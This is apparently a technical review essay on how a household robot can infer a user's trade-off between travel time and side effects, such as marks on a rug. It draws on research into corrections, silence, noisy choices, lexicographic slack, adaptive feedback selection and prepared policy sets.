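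Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The feedback is good enough for the decision if any two reward functions that would produce the same feedback also lead to the same decision.

Unlimited feedback on the original rug, from a user who never makes mistakes, divides the possible weights into three groups: below 2/3, from 2/3 to 5, and above 5. The second rug requires knowing whether the weight is above or below 2, which this feedback can't determine if the weight is in the middle group. Corrections on both rugs divide the weights at 2/3, 2 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces ambiguity if each makes a distinction that the other misses.

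A robot that has seen only the original rug can still make some safe predictions about other rugs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects economics with machine learning, cites earlier results showing that some predictions about a changed setting are the same for every reward function that fits the data, even though the data don't single one out. For the third rug, for example, every *w* between 2/3 and 5 gives the same answer.

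On the second rug, the robot must choose without knowing *w*. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the rewards that fit the feedback, and proposes a method that is robust to every reward in that set. One simple way to be robust is to compare the worst cases. Crossing makes the penalty 15 higher than necessary if *w* is 5, while going around makes it about 6.7 higher than necessary if *w* is 2/3, so going around is safer. A robot that kept only the single estimate of 1.1, which the additive rule gave with a step size of 0.1, would have crossed.

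### What silence shows

Most of the time the user does nothing, and that may be evidence too. Suppose the robot has learned from being corrected from route A to route B, and now follows B without interruption. If the user was watching and would have redirected it to route C had they preferred C, then leaving it alone amounts to choosing B over C. The robot can update its probabilities as if the user had corrected it from C to B.

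If the user was in another room, the probabilities shouldn't change at all. If the robot isn't sure, it can use

P(silence) = *q* × P(B over C) + (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the probability that the user was watching. The table uses the four candidate weights from before, with β = 1.

| Candidate *w* | Not watching | Even chance of watching | Certainly watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
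| 2 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

A single run without corrections practically rules out a *w* of 8 if the user was watching, but only makes it less likely if there was a 50% chance that they were.

Even an attentive user may put up with a route they don't like, because stepping in takes effort. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) includes this effort in a model of when people intervene. In the model, a person compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and becomes likely to step in when the difference in value exceeds *c*, the effort of intervening. In the paper's example, a robot arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter, and a person is more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the possible damage is worse.

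In the rug example, *c* can be measured in minutes. Leaving random error aside, a user who sees the robot on route B will move it to C only if the gain, 2*w* − 10, is greater than *c*. If *c* is 4, silence shows only that *w* is below 7, whereas it would show that *w* is below 5 if intervening took no effort. The same effort makes a correction more informative. A user who moves the robot from A to B must gain more than 4, so 6*w* − 4 is greater than 4 and *w* is above 4/3, whereas without the effort it would only have to be above 2/3. A robot that ignores effort will therefore set both limits on *w* too low.

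Whether a user corrects the robot also depends on what they expect it to do. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, people decide whether to intervene before they see the robot's next action. A user might leave a robot alone as it approaches the rug because they assume it is about to turn. Their method, MILE, therefore learns a model of what the person expects along with the robot's policy. In four simulated tasks, with 15 episodes of supervised practice each, MILE matched or outperformed every method they compared it with. But the simulated supervisors decided when to intervene using the same model that MILE uses, which gave it an advantage it may not have with real people.

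Real people step in for more varied reasons. Wang and colleagues report from their earlier work that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent. If so, the same user with the same *w* might correct one robot and not another.

The robot can also draw the wrong conclusion when a user repeatedly doesn't override it. With β = 1, the model predicts that a watchful user whose *w* is 4 will override route B in favour of C about one time in eight, because the two routes are nearly equal for them. If this user is in fact perfectly consistent and never overrides B, then after twenty runs the probability of a *w* of 4 drops from 0.41 to 0.06, and that of a *w* of 2 rises to 0.73. The robot has mistaken the user's consistency for a lower *w*. It would make a similar mistake if it counted twenty unwatched runs as twenty decisions not to override it.

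### Noisy choices and the scale of the weights

Choices alone can't separate the overall size of the weights from β. If a user cared twice as much about both minutes and marks, they would rank the routes in the same order, but under the noisy-choice model they would make fewer mistakes, exactly as if β had doubled. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves like a highly irrational one with a lot at stake.

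The overall size doesn't matter for *w*, which is a ratio. The danger is in assuming a value for β and getting it wrong. Suppose a user picks B over A 88% of the time. Under the model, this means that

β(6*w* − 4) = 2

The same record gives *w* = 1 if β = 1 and *w* = 4 if β = 0.1, so it can't distinguish a careful user who cares a little about marks from an erratic one who cares a lot.

A choice between B and C distinguishes the two users. The careful user would pick B more than 99.9% of the time, and the erratic one only 55% of the time. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalised AI models, gives the general condition. Once we fix the scale of the weights (the paper makes them add up to 1), choices determine both the weights and the noise level if the options differ in enough independent ways. With two objectives, two pairs of routes are enough if they offer different exchange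 rates. Here, one pair, A and B, offers 6 fewer marks for 4 extra minutes, and the other, B and C, offers 2 fewer for 10. A pair offering 3 fewer marks for 2 extra minutes would add nothing to A and B, because the rate is the same.

The robot could also measure β separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a case where we already know how much better one option is. Two clean routes that differ only in time would work. If one is 2 minutes shorter and the user picks it 73% of the time, β is 0.5.

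A user who makes mistakes can reveal more about *w* than one who doesn't. A perfectly consistent user always picks B over A, which shows only that *w* is above 2/3. If the user sometimes picks A by mistake, the frequency of those mistakes depends on how much better B is, so it determines *w* when β is known. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while noisy ones can also reveal the size of the differences between them.

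They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. With β = 0.1 and a true *w* of 4, fifty choices between A and B would leave a standard error of about 0.7 in *w*, even if the robot knew β exactly. With β = 1, the same user would pick A about once in 500 million choices, so the robot would never see a slip to learn from. In practice, a few corrections on different rugs help more than many on the same one.

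### Different rewards, same choices

So far the robot has known that the penalty is minutes plus *w* times marks, and has had to learn only *w*. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, often starts with much less knowledge of the reward's form. If the reward can be a separate number for every action in every place, many different reward functions fit the user's behaviour, even when that behaviour is known perfectly.

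In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out how much behaviour reveals about a user's reward function when the user chooses noisily, with a known noise level, in an environment the robot fully understands. Their first theorem shows that, for any set of numbers describing how valuable it is to be in each place, exactly one reward function fits both those numbers and the user's behaviour. The behaviour therefore gives no information about how valuable the places are.

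They also give a counting argument. A floor with 100 squares and four possible moves from each has 400 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the four moves must add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only three independent numbers per square, or 300. That leaves 100 free, one for each square.

Suppose the user always turns left at the door, away from the rug. The robot can explain this equally well by a dislike of marks or by the user enjoying turning left at the door and not caring what happens next. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until somebody moves the rug. Cao and colleagues describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones.

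Moving the rug also solves the problem. Their second theorem applies when we know how a user behaves in two environments with the same reward function but different consequences for actions. If the environments differ enough, only one reward function fits the user's behaviour in both, up to an added constant. If the user turns right once the rug is on the left, they weren't turning left for its own sake. Watching the user at two different levels of patience (rates of discounting future rewards) can have the same effect.

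The leftover constant doesn't affect *w*, because it also applies to every minute after the robot has arrived and so cancels out between routes. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on users who choose without noise, where the scale of the reward also remains unknown. That doesn't affect *w* either, because rescaling the reward doesn't change the ratio. But two environments that barely differ are of little use, because small errors in the observed behaviour then cause large errors in the inferred reward.

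Later papers extend the first theorem without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers much more general environments, including continuous ones, and finds the same ambiguity. It also finds that the reward for anything the user never does is completely undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data from one environment don't resolve this. To learn more, we have to restrict the form of the reward or fix some of its values in advance.

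A penalty of minutes plus *w* times marks is a strong restriction of this kind, since it cannot represent a user's enjoyment of left turns. If β is known, the frequencies of a noisy user's choices then determine *w* unless all the available routes leave equally many marks. These theorems are therefore less discouraging for learning a single trade-off weight than they look, but they are a reason not to learn *w* and an unrestricted penalty function together from behaviour in one room. The restriction also has to be true of the user. A robot whose penalty omits a relevant feature can learn a precise but wrong *w*.

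Skalse and colleagues describe another kind of freedom, which arises when an action can turn out in several ways. The user's choices then depend only on the action's average reward. Suppose crossing the corner of the rug is equally likely to leave no marks or 4, depending on whether the robot's wheels are damp, for an average of 2. A penalty of *w* for each mark then fits the user's choices as well as a flat penalty of 2*w* for each crossing, even if it leaves no marks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same ambiguity in its analysis of noisy users.

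On a wet day, when every crossing leaves 4 marks, the two explanations lead to different routes. For a user with a *w* of 3, a penalty per mark gives route B a total of 26, so route C is better at 24. A flat penalty gives B a total of 20, so the robot crosses. Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large, because a reward function that fits all the old choices can give any value to an action whose consequences differ in the new setting. A robot that counts marks avoids this because it already assumes that the penalty depends on the marks.

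### Side effects that move together

Counting marks isn't enough if something else always changes with them. Suppose the robot also passes close to a floor lamp whenever it crosses the rug. Route A spends 4 seconds near the lamp, route B 1 second and route C none, so the seconds near the lamp are always half the number of marks. If *v* is the user's weight on each of those seconds, then the penalty is

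minutes + *w* × marks + *v* × marks / 2

and only *w* + *v*/2 affects the choice. A user who cares about the rug (*w* = 4, *v* = 0) and one who cares about the lamp (*w* = 0, *v* = 8) would make the same corrections forever. The robot would still choose the right route for both of them until someone moved the lamp.

The one-at-a-time rule of Losey and colleagues handles such cases by assuming that the user meant only one feature. That may well be a good guess, but the correction itself contains no evidence for it. Such evidence would have to come from a case where the marks change and the lamp stays the same, or the reverse.

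Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, so either could be the reason for the correction. The scene edits of Ngui and colleagues can separate the two reasons, because moving the laptop while the arm's path stays fixed leaves only the laptop to explain the change.

Their system, called FERRET, learns from traces. A trace starts with the robot or the object in a bad position and moves it to an acceptable one, and a neural network learns a score that falls along the way. The researchers compared three versions with an older method, FERL, which uses traces of the robot's motion. One version, the relational model, receives the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, so moving the laptop left has the same effect as moving the hand right. The other two are graph models, which have to learn the relations between objects.

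In the first of three scenarios, the models had to learn that the arm shouldn't pass over a laptop. All of them learned this from traces in which the robot moved, although one graph model needed more traces. When the laptop moved instead, only the relational model learned much the same thing. The graph models marked too large an area as bad, and FERL picked up only small areas directly over the laptop, because its input didn't contain enough information about the scene.

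In the second scenario, a cup stood next to the laptop. Only scene edits worked there, because moving the robot took it away from both objects at once, much as leaving the rug takes it away from the lamp. The relational model learned from the scene edits, but the graph models again marked too wide an area, and FERL didn't connect the penalty with the laptop at all.

In the third scenario, the arm had to avoid the laptop while carrying an open cup but could pass over it with a closed one. The researchers moved only the robot, and they added traces with the closed cup to show that every position was equally acceptable. FERL's inputs don't include whether a cup is open, so it learned the same penalty for both. The graph models did best on the closed cup, with an error close to zero. So no model was best in every scenario, and the one that separated the laptop from the cup relied on relations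 that the researchers had designed by hand.

The researchers made the traces themselves and knew which feature the models were supposed to learn, so these results show what an ideal scene edit could teach a robot. People at home might move the cup along with the laptop, or stop editing before the scene is acceptable to them.

The study also doesn't measure a trade-off weight. FERRET outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how bad a position is, which corresponds to part of the penalty function. The robot's motion stays fixed during an edit, so its travel time does too. If the user moved the rug out from under route A, that would show that they dislike marks, but not how many minutes they would give up to avoid one, unless they stopped moving the rug exactly where the route became acceptable.

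## How does the agent learn which effects the user minds?

A robot that has no information about rugs first needs a penalty function. The user can't comment on every action, so the robot has to generalize from a few comments to situations nobody has mentioned. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' method, the robot collects feedback on particular actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for all the others, and then replans its task using the predicted penalties.

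The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses features such as the type of floor and whether the robot is pushing the box, so a complaint about one square of the rug also counts against the other squares.

The framework is for side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, appear as soon as the agent acts, and always follow the same action in the same place. It also assumes that the agent can already do its task. The penalties form a reward function separate from the task reward, so mistakes in learning about rugs can't change the task reward for pushing boxes.

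### Task first, side effects second

Saisubramanian and colleagues rank completing the task above avoiding side effects, instead of using a weight *w* to subtract the learned penalties from the task reward. They argue that minutes and cleaning costs have different units, and that a weight takes effort to tune and doesn't guarantee how well the agent will do its task.

Under a strict ranking, the robot would have to take route A because it is the fastest, regardless of the effect on the rug. The slack δ lets the robot give up a limited amount of task reward to reduce the penalty.

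| Slack | Routes the robot may take | Route it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 minutes | A | A |
| From 4 to just under 14 minutes | A, B | B |
| 14 minutes or more | A, B, C | C |

The formal version applies the slack one action at a time. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total task reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then does the task as well as possible. The agent may take *a* only if

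highest *Q* available in *s* − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ η, where η = (1 − γ)δ

and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. From these allowed actions, the agent picks the ones that lead to the lowest total penalty. Even if it loses η at every step, the discounted losses add up to η / (1 − γ), which is exactly δ, so the agent never exceeds its slack.

This rule can be too strict. With γ = 0.95, the value in the experiments, η is one twentieth of the slack. If the robot commits to one of the three routes in a single step at the door, choosing route C uses up the whole slack in that step. That is twenty times what the rule allows for one step, so the rule excludes C even though the total loss would be acceptable. The table avoids this problem by applying the slack to whole routes.

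### Where the slack comes from

Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm for estimating the slack. The agent solves its task while ignoring side effects, removes every action that causes one, and solves the task again. The slack is the difference between the two results. If the agent cannot reach its goal without those actions, the algorithm returns infinity.

In the rug example, the first solution is route A, which takes 10 minutes, and the second is route C, which takes 24, so the slack is 14 minutes. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that this difference is the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, provided the agent knows which actions cause them and solves both problems exactly.

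But the result depends only on the room and the task. A user with a *w* of 1 and a user with a *w* of 6 both get a slack of 14 minutes, and the robot takes route C for both, which the second user wants but the first likes less than route B.

The robot also uses as much of the slack as it needs to reduce side effects, however small the reduction. The first 4 minutes on the rug remove 6 marks, while the last 10 remove only 2. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and let the user override the slack if it exceeds the user's tolerance. They add that choosing the right value can be hard because it requires a deep understanding of the trade-off.

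*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes an absolute slack, a fixed amount, from a relative slack, a fraction of the best achievable value. Route B needs a relative slack of 40% of the fastest time, and route C needs 140%. A relative slack is easier to carry over from short tasks to long ones, but somebody still has to choose the percentage.

### What the agent records

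Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several kinds of feedback. Only exact penalties give the agent a number. With the other kinds, the agent records either zero or a fixed penalty *k*, the largest in the problem.

| Feedback | What the user does | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | States the penalty for an action picked at random | The stated number |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action that has a side effect | *k* if rejected, 0 if approved |
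| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | *k* if rejected, 0 if approved |
| Correction | Watches the robot and replaces unacceptable actions | 0 for the replacement and for actions the user allows, *k* for every other action at the point of interruption |
| Demonstration | Does the whole task acceptably | *k* where the robot would have acted differently, 0 where it would have done the same |

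Strict approval gives a faint smudge the same penalty as a ruined rug, and lenient approval gives the smudge no penalty. A demonstration provides no information about places the user didn't go. The robot uses the demonstration only to find where its own plan differs, so it also penalises harmless differences.

The agent can also learn without a person by trying random actions and receiving a penalty signal. This would be risky on a real road, so Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest a simulator, where the designer has to specify the penalties.

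### What a correction rules out

The rule for corrections makes the strong assumption that every action except the replacement is unacceptable at the point where the user steps in. Suppose the robot is at the door, about to take route A, which leaves 8 marks, and the user sends it along route B, which leaves 2. The agent records a penalty of *k* for A and 0 for B, as it should if B is acceptable. But it also records *k* for route C, which leaves no marks. A model trained on these records would learn that leaving 8 marks is bad, leaving 2 is fine, and leaving none is as bad as leaving 8.

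Saisubramanian and colleagues recognise that the assumption biases what the agent learns, because several actions may be acceptable. Their framework also assumes that the user picks a replacement because of its side effects, but a real user may know that C is cleaner and still choose B because C takes 10 minutes longer. That correction contains information about *w*, but the agent treats it as information about dirt.

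The agent also assumes that any action the user allows is acceptable, although silence can have other causes.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested similar assumptions on people. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks, for a total of 24 training runs. The gap in quality between the robot's action and the best available one was about the same whether or not people stepped in. Instead, people stepped in when the robot had made little or no progress over the preceding moments.

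The actions people substituted weren't reliably good either. By Teegavarapu and colleagues' measure, they were worse than both an expert policy and human demonstrations. In the situations where people had stepped in, the robot eventually learned to favor other actions that were worth at least as much. The researchers attribute this to tasks having several solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or the right.

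Their method therefore adds a bonus to the actions people took without marking the alternatives as bad. It also keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps, so that the robot isn't rewarded for the mistake that made someone intervene. Its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods. The tests didn't measure side effects, but the same caution makes sense in the rug example, where a bonus for route B would not change the value the robot assigns to route C.

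### Box-pushing and driving

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the forms of feedback in two simulated worlds, each with five maps of 15 by 15 squares. In the first, a robot pushed a box to a goal, and each action took one unit of time. Pushing the box over one type of surface caused a severe side effect, and pushing it over another caused a mild one. In the second, a car received a task penalty of 1 for crossing a square at high speed or 2 for crossing it at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle caused a mild side effect, or a severe one if pedestrians were nearby.

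An oracle, a program with perfect information about the side effects, stood in for the user. The researchers varied the amount of feedback up to 7,000 queries and averaged the results over 100 runs.

Corrections needed the fewest samples when the agent could avoid side effects completely, but they rely on the strong assumption that the oracle always supplies an acceptable action, which a hurried person might not do. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced side effects considerably with 500 samples. Lenient approval did less well because it missed the mild ones. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but didn't always remove side effects, even with more samples.

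Random exploration also worked, whether the agent chose a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The agent mostly visited the area around its usual path, which was often the area it needed to know about.

For comparison, the researchers ran the modified relative reachability penalty, a weighted sum, with side effects learned from exact answers. It did badly at every budget, but with perfect knowledge of the side effects it did much better and sometimes matched the agent that knew everything. So in these tests, errors in the learned penalties seem to have hurt the weighted sum more than they hurt the agent with a slack.

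The researchers also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the algorithm's estimate. A larger slack tended to reduce the penalty and had little effect on how efficiently the agent did the task. Detours took little extra effort on these maps, so the tests don't show what happens when avoiding the last few marks takes as much effort as it does on the rug.

This learning depends on the agent being able to perceive what the user minds. When the researchers removed surface type from the features, the box-pushing robot could no longer connect side effects with the floor. It received complaints about pushing the box in some places and approval for pushing it in others, but could not tell these places apart.

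### When the robot can't avoid the damage

The researchers also made box-pushing maps on which every path to the goal caused some side effect. The slack algorithm returns infinity on these maps, so they used a slack of 15% of the task's expected cost instead. They chose this value because the estimates for the other maps were typically within 15%.

Strict approval did worse when every path caused some damage, because the agent had to find the least bad path and strict approval gives all damage the same penalty. Demonstrations had done worse than most other feedback on the easier maps, but here they matched the rest.

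The 15% rule is reasonable for those maps, but it doesn't work for the rug. There, 15% of 10 minutes gives the robot 1.5 minutes of slack, and even route B needs 4. So the robot would take route A for every user, no matter how much they disliked marks or how well it had learned to recognise them.

If the rug covers the whole floor, learning that the user minds damage to it helps little, because the agent can't avoid the rug. Some earlier methods ask the user what the agent may change, and stop the agent when side effects are unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest changing the room instead, for instance by covering the rug with a protective sheet. Their algorithm chooses the change that reduces the penalty most, after subtracting an amount for the effort of making the change. In box-pushing tests, it found a change that prevented the side effects after seeing at most five of the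 robot's paths.

### Choosing where to ask, and how

A user would not answer 7,000 questions about a rug, so *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to learn more from each answer. The method, adaptive feedback selection, chooses both the situations to ask about and the form of feedback to request.

The agent starts by grouping situations with similar features, such as squares on the rug and squares on bare floor. In each round, it compares the new feedback with what its model had predicted. Suppose the model predicted that all four actions in some square were harmless, and the user then says that one has a severe side effect. The predicted shares of harmless, mild and severe actions were 100%, 0% and 0%, but the shares in the feedback are 75%, 0% and 25%. The agent measures this gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,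 a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the next round, it asks more questions about groups with larger gaps and at least one about every group.

The available forms of feedback include approvals, corrections, demonstrations of single actions and choices of the safer of two actions. Users can also label a rejected or corrected action as mild or severe. For each form *f*, the agent calculates

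score(*f*) = ψ(*f*) / (*V*(*f*) × *C*(*f*)) + √(log *t* / (*n*(*f*) + ε))

Here ψ is the probability that the user will respond in that form, *C* is the effort it takes them, *t* is the round, *n* is how often the agent has received that form, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second term is a bonus for forms the agent has rarely used.

*V* is the average gap between the feedback and the model's predictions after retraining. The paper calls this information gain and says the method maximises it. But *V* is in the denominator of the score, as it was in an earlier version by Anand and Saisubramanian (2024). Other things being equal, a form of feedback therefore scores higher when the retrained model's predictions are closer to the answers, not when the answers differed from its earlier predictions.

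Anand and colleagues tested the method with simulated users in three worlds. A robot crossed a city with grass and puddles, walked through a room full of vases, or pushed a box that it could wrap to prevent damage. They compared the method with alternatives such as always requesting the easiest form of feedback or asking about random situations. Adaptive selection had similar or lower penalties for side effects in all three worlds. It did about as well when it stopped early, once the gap between feedback and predictions was small enough.

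### The study with a robot arm

Thirty people then taught a real robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting the objects in between. Each participant first rated how likely they were to respond to each form of feedback and how much effort it took, then taught the robot with four methods, in varying order.

| Method | Average penalty | Workload (1 to 7) | Competence (1 to 9) |
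|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Reward inference, an earlier method | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Adaptive situations, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Adaptive form, random situations | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

Choosing both the situation and the form of feedback clearly mattered, since the penalty more than doubled when the robot chose only one. The adaptive method's advantage over reward inference, which picks the form based on how reliably the user gives it, is less certain because the difference is 1.17 and the standard error of the adaptive method's average is 1.21.

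Reward inference was significantly more work for participants than the version with random situations, but no other methods differed significantly in workload. Among the forms of feedback, participants rated approving an action (2.11) as significantly less work than demonstrating one (2.62).

The researchers decided in advance which collisions counted as mild or severe. For example, hitting a fragile object with the plush toy was mild, while hitting one with the rigid box was severe. The study therefore shows how well people can teach a given penalty function, but it doesn't measure how much delay they would accept to protect their own vase.

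### The exchange rate is still a setting

After learning the penalties, the adaptive method plans with a weighted sum, and Anand and colleagues set the weight *w* to 1 in all their experiments. The penalty is 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one, and each move counts as 1. The robot will therefore take up to 5 extra moves to avoid a mild side effect and up to 10 to avoid a severe one, whoever the user is.

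In the simulated city, the average cost of reaching the goal was 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 64.8 for one that had learned about them with adaptive selection, an increase of 79%. The increase was 46% in the room with vases and 21% in the box-pushing world. A robot with perfect knowledge of the penalties had a cost of 51.4 in the city. Whether a 79% increase is acceptable depends on the user's *w*, though Anand and colleagues say that their method doesn't affect the task substantially.

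The framework with a slack has the same gap. The agent learns the penalties from feedback, but it doesn't learn the slack that way. Instead, an algorithm computes the slack without using the user's preferences, the researchers choose a percentage, or the user sets it directly.

*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) comes closer to learning priorities. In its example, a car should put travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a busy city and a smooth surface first in a construction zone. The agent infers from an expert's trips which context applies in each place, but it is given the ranking for each context in advance and doesn't learn a slack. In the rug example, putting time first always gives route A and putting cleanliness first always gives route C, so no ranking gives route B.

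### Setting both from the same feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues propose helping users choose a slack by showing them several solutions and letting them pick. In the rug example, the robot could offer route A with no slack, route B with 4 minutes and route C with 14. Picking B shows that the user's slack is at least 4 minutes but less than 14, and that *w* is between 2/3 and 5.

The two results can lead to different behavior in other rooms. Suppose a user has a *w* of 4. On the second rug from earlier, where going around takes 10 extra minutes and saves 5 marks, the user wants the robot to go around, so the slack has to be at least 10. On another rug, where going around takes 5 extra minutes and saves one mark, the user wants it to cross, so the slack has to be less than 5. No single slack works for both rugs, so to reuse what it learned about this user, the agent should store *w* and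 calculate the slack for each room.

*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru et al., 2019) shows how users' choices can set such weights directly. Users drew traffic rules on a map of a simulated factory, such as areas to avoid and speed-limit zones. Each rule had an unknown weight, measured in time. The system then showed users pairs of paths, with each path's duration and the rules it broke, and asked which was better. If a user accepts a path that breaks a rule, the time saved must be worth at least as much to them as the rule. A correction from one route to another gives the same inequality in the rug example.

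The system at first treated every rule as unbreakable, then asked each of the 31 participants up to 20 questions. All but one accepted at least one path that broke their original rules. Before the questions, the robot's trips took 1.81 times as long as they would have without any rules. Afterwards they took 1.55 times as long, a reduction of about 14%. The participants had apparently drawn the rules without knowing how much they would slow the robot, which is a good reason not to treat a user's first complaint about a side effect as a ban.

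A related method, from *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019), allows for mistakes in the user's answers. It groups together all the weights that lead to the same best path. In the rug example, each route has one group, and route B's is in the middle. Suppose each group starts with a probability of one third and the user answers correctly 90% of the time. If they choose B over A and B over C, the probability of B's group rises to 82%. The calculation needs an estimate of how often the user is right, but not a value for β.

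The same kind of choice can show which effects the user minds more. Suppose the robot might scratch a wooden floor as well as dirty the rug. The user has already shown that avoiding a mark is worth between 2/3 and 5 minutes to them, and now accepts an 8-minute detour to avoid one scratch. Avoiding a scratch is therefore worth at least 8/5 = 1.6 times as much to them as avoiding a mark. If we use one mark as the unit, *w* is still between 2/3 and 5, and the penalty function must assign a scratch a penalty of at least 1.6.

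This works only if the user knows how much time each option takes and how much damage it does, and the agent has features that distinguish scratches from marks. In the factory study, the users supplied those features by drawing the rules. A household robot would have to discover them, which is the purpose of the learned penalty function.

The agent could therefore learn the penalty function and *w* from different kinds of feedback. When a user labels a mark as mild and a scratch as severe, the labels describe only the damage, so the agent can use them to train the penalty function. A user who sends the robot along route B instead of C is weighing damage against time, so that correction should update *w*. Adaptive feedback selection already collects both kinds of feedback, but it turns them all into severity labels. To learn *w* as well, it would have to record which options the user turned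 down and how long each would have taken.

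## Can the agent switch between prepared policies instead?

A robot that stores *w* has to plan again whenever its estimate changes. This is quick with three known routes, but an agent that learned its task through thousands of practice runs may need much of that practice again for each new weight. Alternatively, the agent can do all its training first, learning a range of policies with different trade-offs, and then use the user's feedback to choose among them.

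### Preparing the set

In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) split this approach into a learning phase that produces a set of policies, a selection phase in which someone picks one, and an execution phase. In the rug example, the robot works out routes A, B and C before it meets the user and stores the minutes and marks for each. If the user moves it from A to B, it follows B from then on. This approach needs no step size, and if someone else moves in, the robot can switch to another route at once.

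The set should contain a best policy for every user the agent might meet. Hayes and colleagues call this a coverage set, and its size depends on which preferences those users might have. Suppose the robot has to cross three rugs, with three possible routes across each. There are 27 combinations of routes, and all of them may be on the Pareto front. But if every user has a single weight *w* that applies to all three rugs, the best route across each rug changes at most twice as *w* rises. The best combination then changes at most six times, so seven combinations are enough. Hayes and colleagues advise designers to learn what they can about users' preferences before training, because the whole Pareto front may be too large to compute.

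More side effects make the problem harder. Most existing methods are efficient only with two to four objectives, according to Vamplew and colleagues. A room with a rug, a lamp, a vase and a cat has five objectives, one for each of these and one for time.

With a set of prepared policies, nobody has to guess the user's trade-off in advance. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first combined the two aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The second examined the policies produced by several utility functions, and some of these were better than any policy from the first.

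A set of policies is also easier to inspect. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has broken a vase and a user who asks why it didn't swerve. An agent with one combined reward can report only that the value of swerving was 3.451 lower, whereas an agent with separate objectives can report that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the dog 0.5% more likely. The user might then dispute the robot's prediction, saying it overestimated the danger to the dog, or its trade-off, saying such a small risk was worth taking.

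Companies already use prepared sets of policies, though users don't always do the choosing. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a recommender system at Pinterest that balances two measures of user activity. Its engineers trained one network, ran it with 25 different trade-off settings and estimated the results from a week of logged data. They discarded every setting that another one beat on both measures. For live tests, they picked one policy near each end of the remaining range and a balanced one in between, considering only policies they expected to do no worse than the current system on either measure.

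The 25 settings can share one network because it estimates the two measures separately, and the estimates are combined only when the agent chooses an action. Other networks take the weights as an input, as in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026).

### Letting corrections choose

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) ran a test with 280 people, using each person's corrections to select the agent's policy. The agent moved around a grid where it could pick up coloured balls, step into lava and walk to a goal. They trained six policies in advance, each with different weights on the balls, the lava and the number of steps.

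In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent, then went back over its moves and gave a better action wherever they disagreed. The system scored candidate policies by

agreement = number of corrected situations in which the policy takes the action the user chose

and proposed the policy with the highest score, counting corrections from earlier rounds as well. In the rug example, a user who moves the robot from A to B gives one point to B and none to A or C. The rule doesn't need a value for β, but it gives every correction the same importance, so a step into lava counts no more than a wasted turn.

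For 69 of the participants, the agent adopted each proposal automatically. Its score improved in 74% of comparisons on the board where the person had just corrected it, but its average score over 18 boards improved in only 65%. So about a third of the switches brought no general improvement, even though the participants knew exactly how many points each ball was worth.

The other participants could refuse a switch after seeing the old and new policies side by side. When the new policy was worse across the 18 boards, participants who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most. The latter group's final agents also scored higher on average than those produced by automatic switching, at 9.77 compared with 8.11.

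This suggests that before switching policies, a robot should show the user what the switch would change elsewhere. Solomon and colleagues used the true score to find the most revealing board, but a household robot doesn't have that score. It could instead look for the room where the two policies differ most in minutes and marks, and let the user judge which policy is better.

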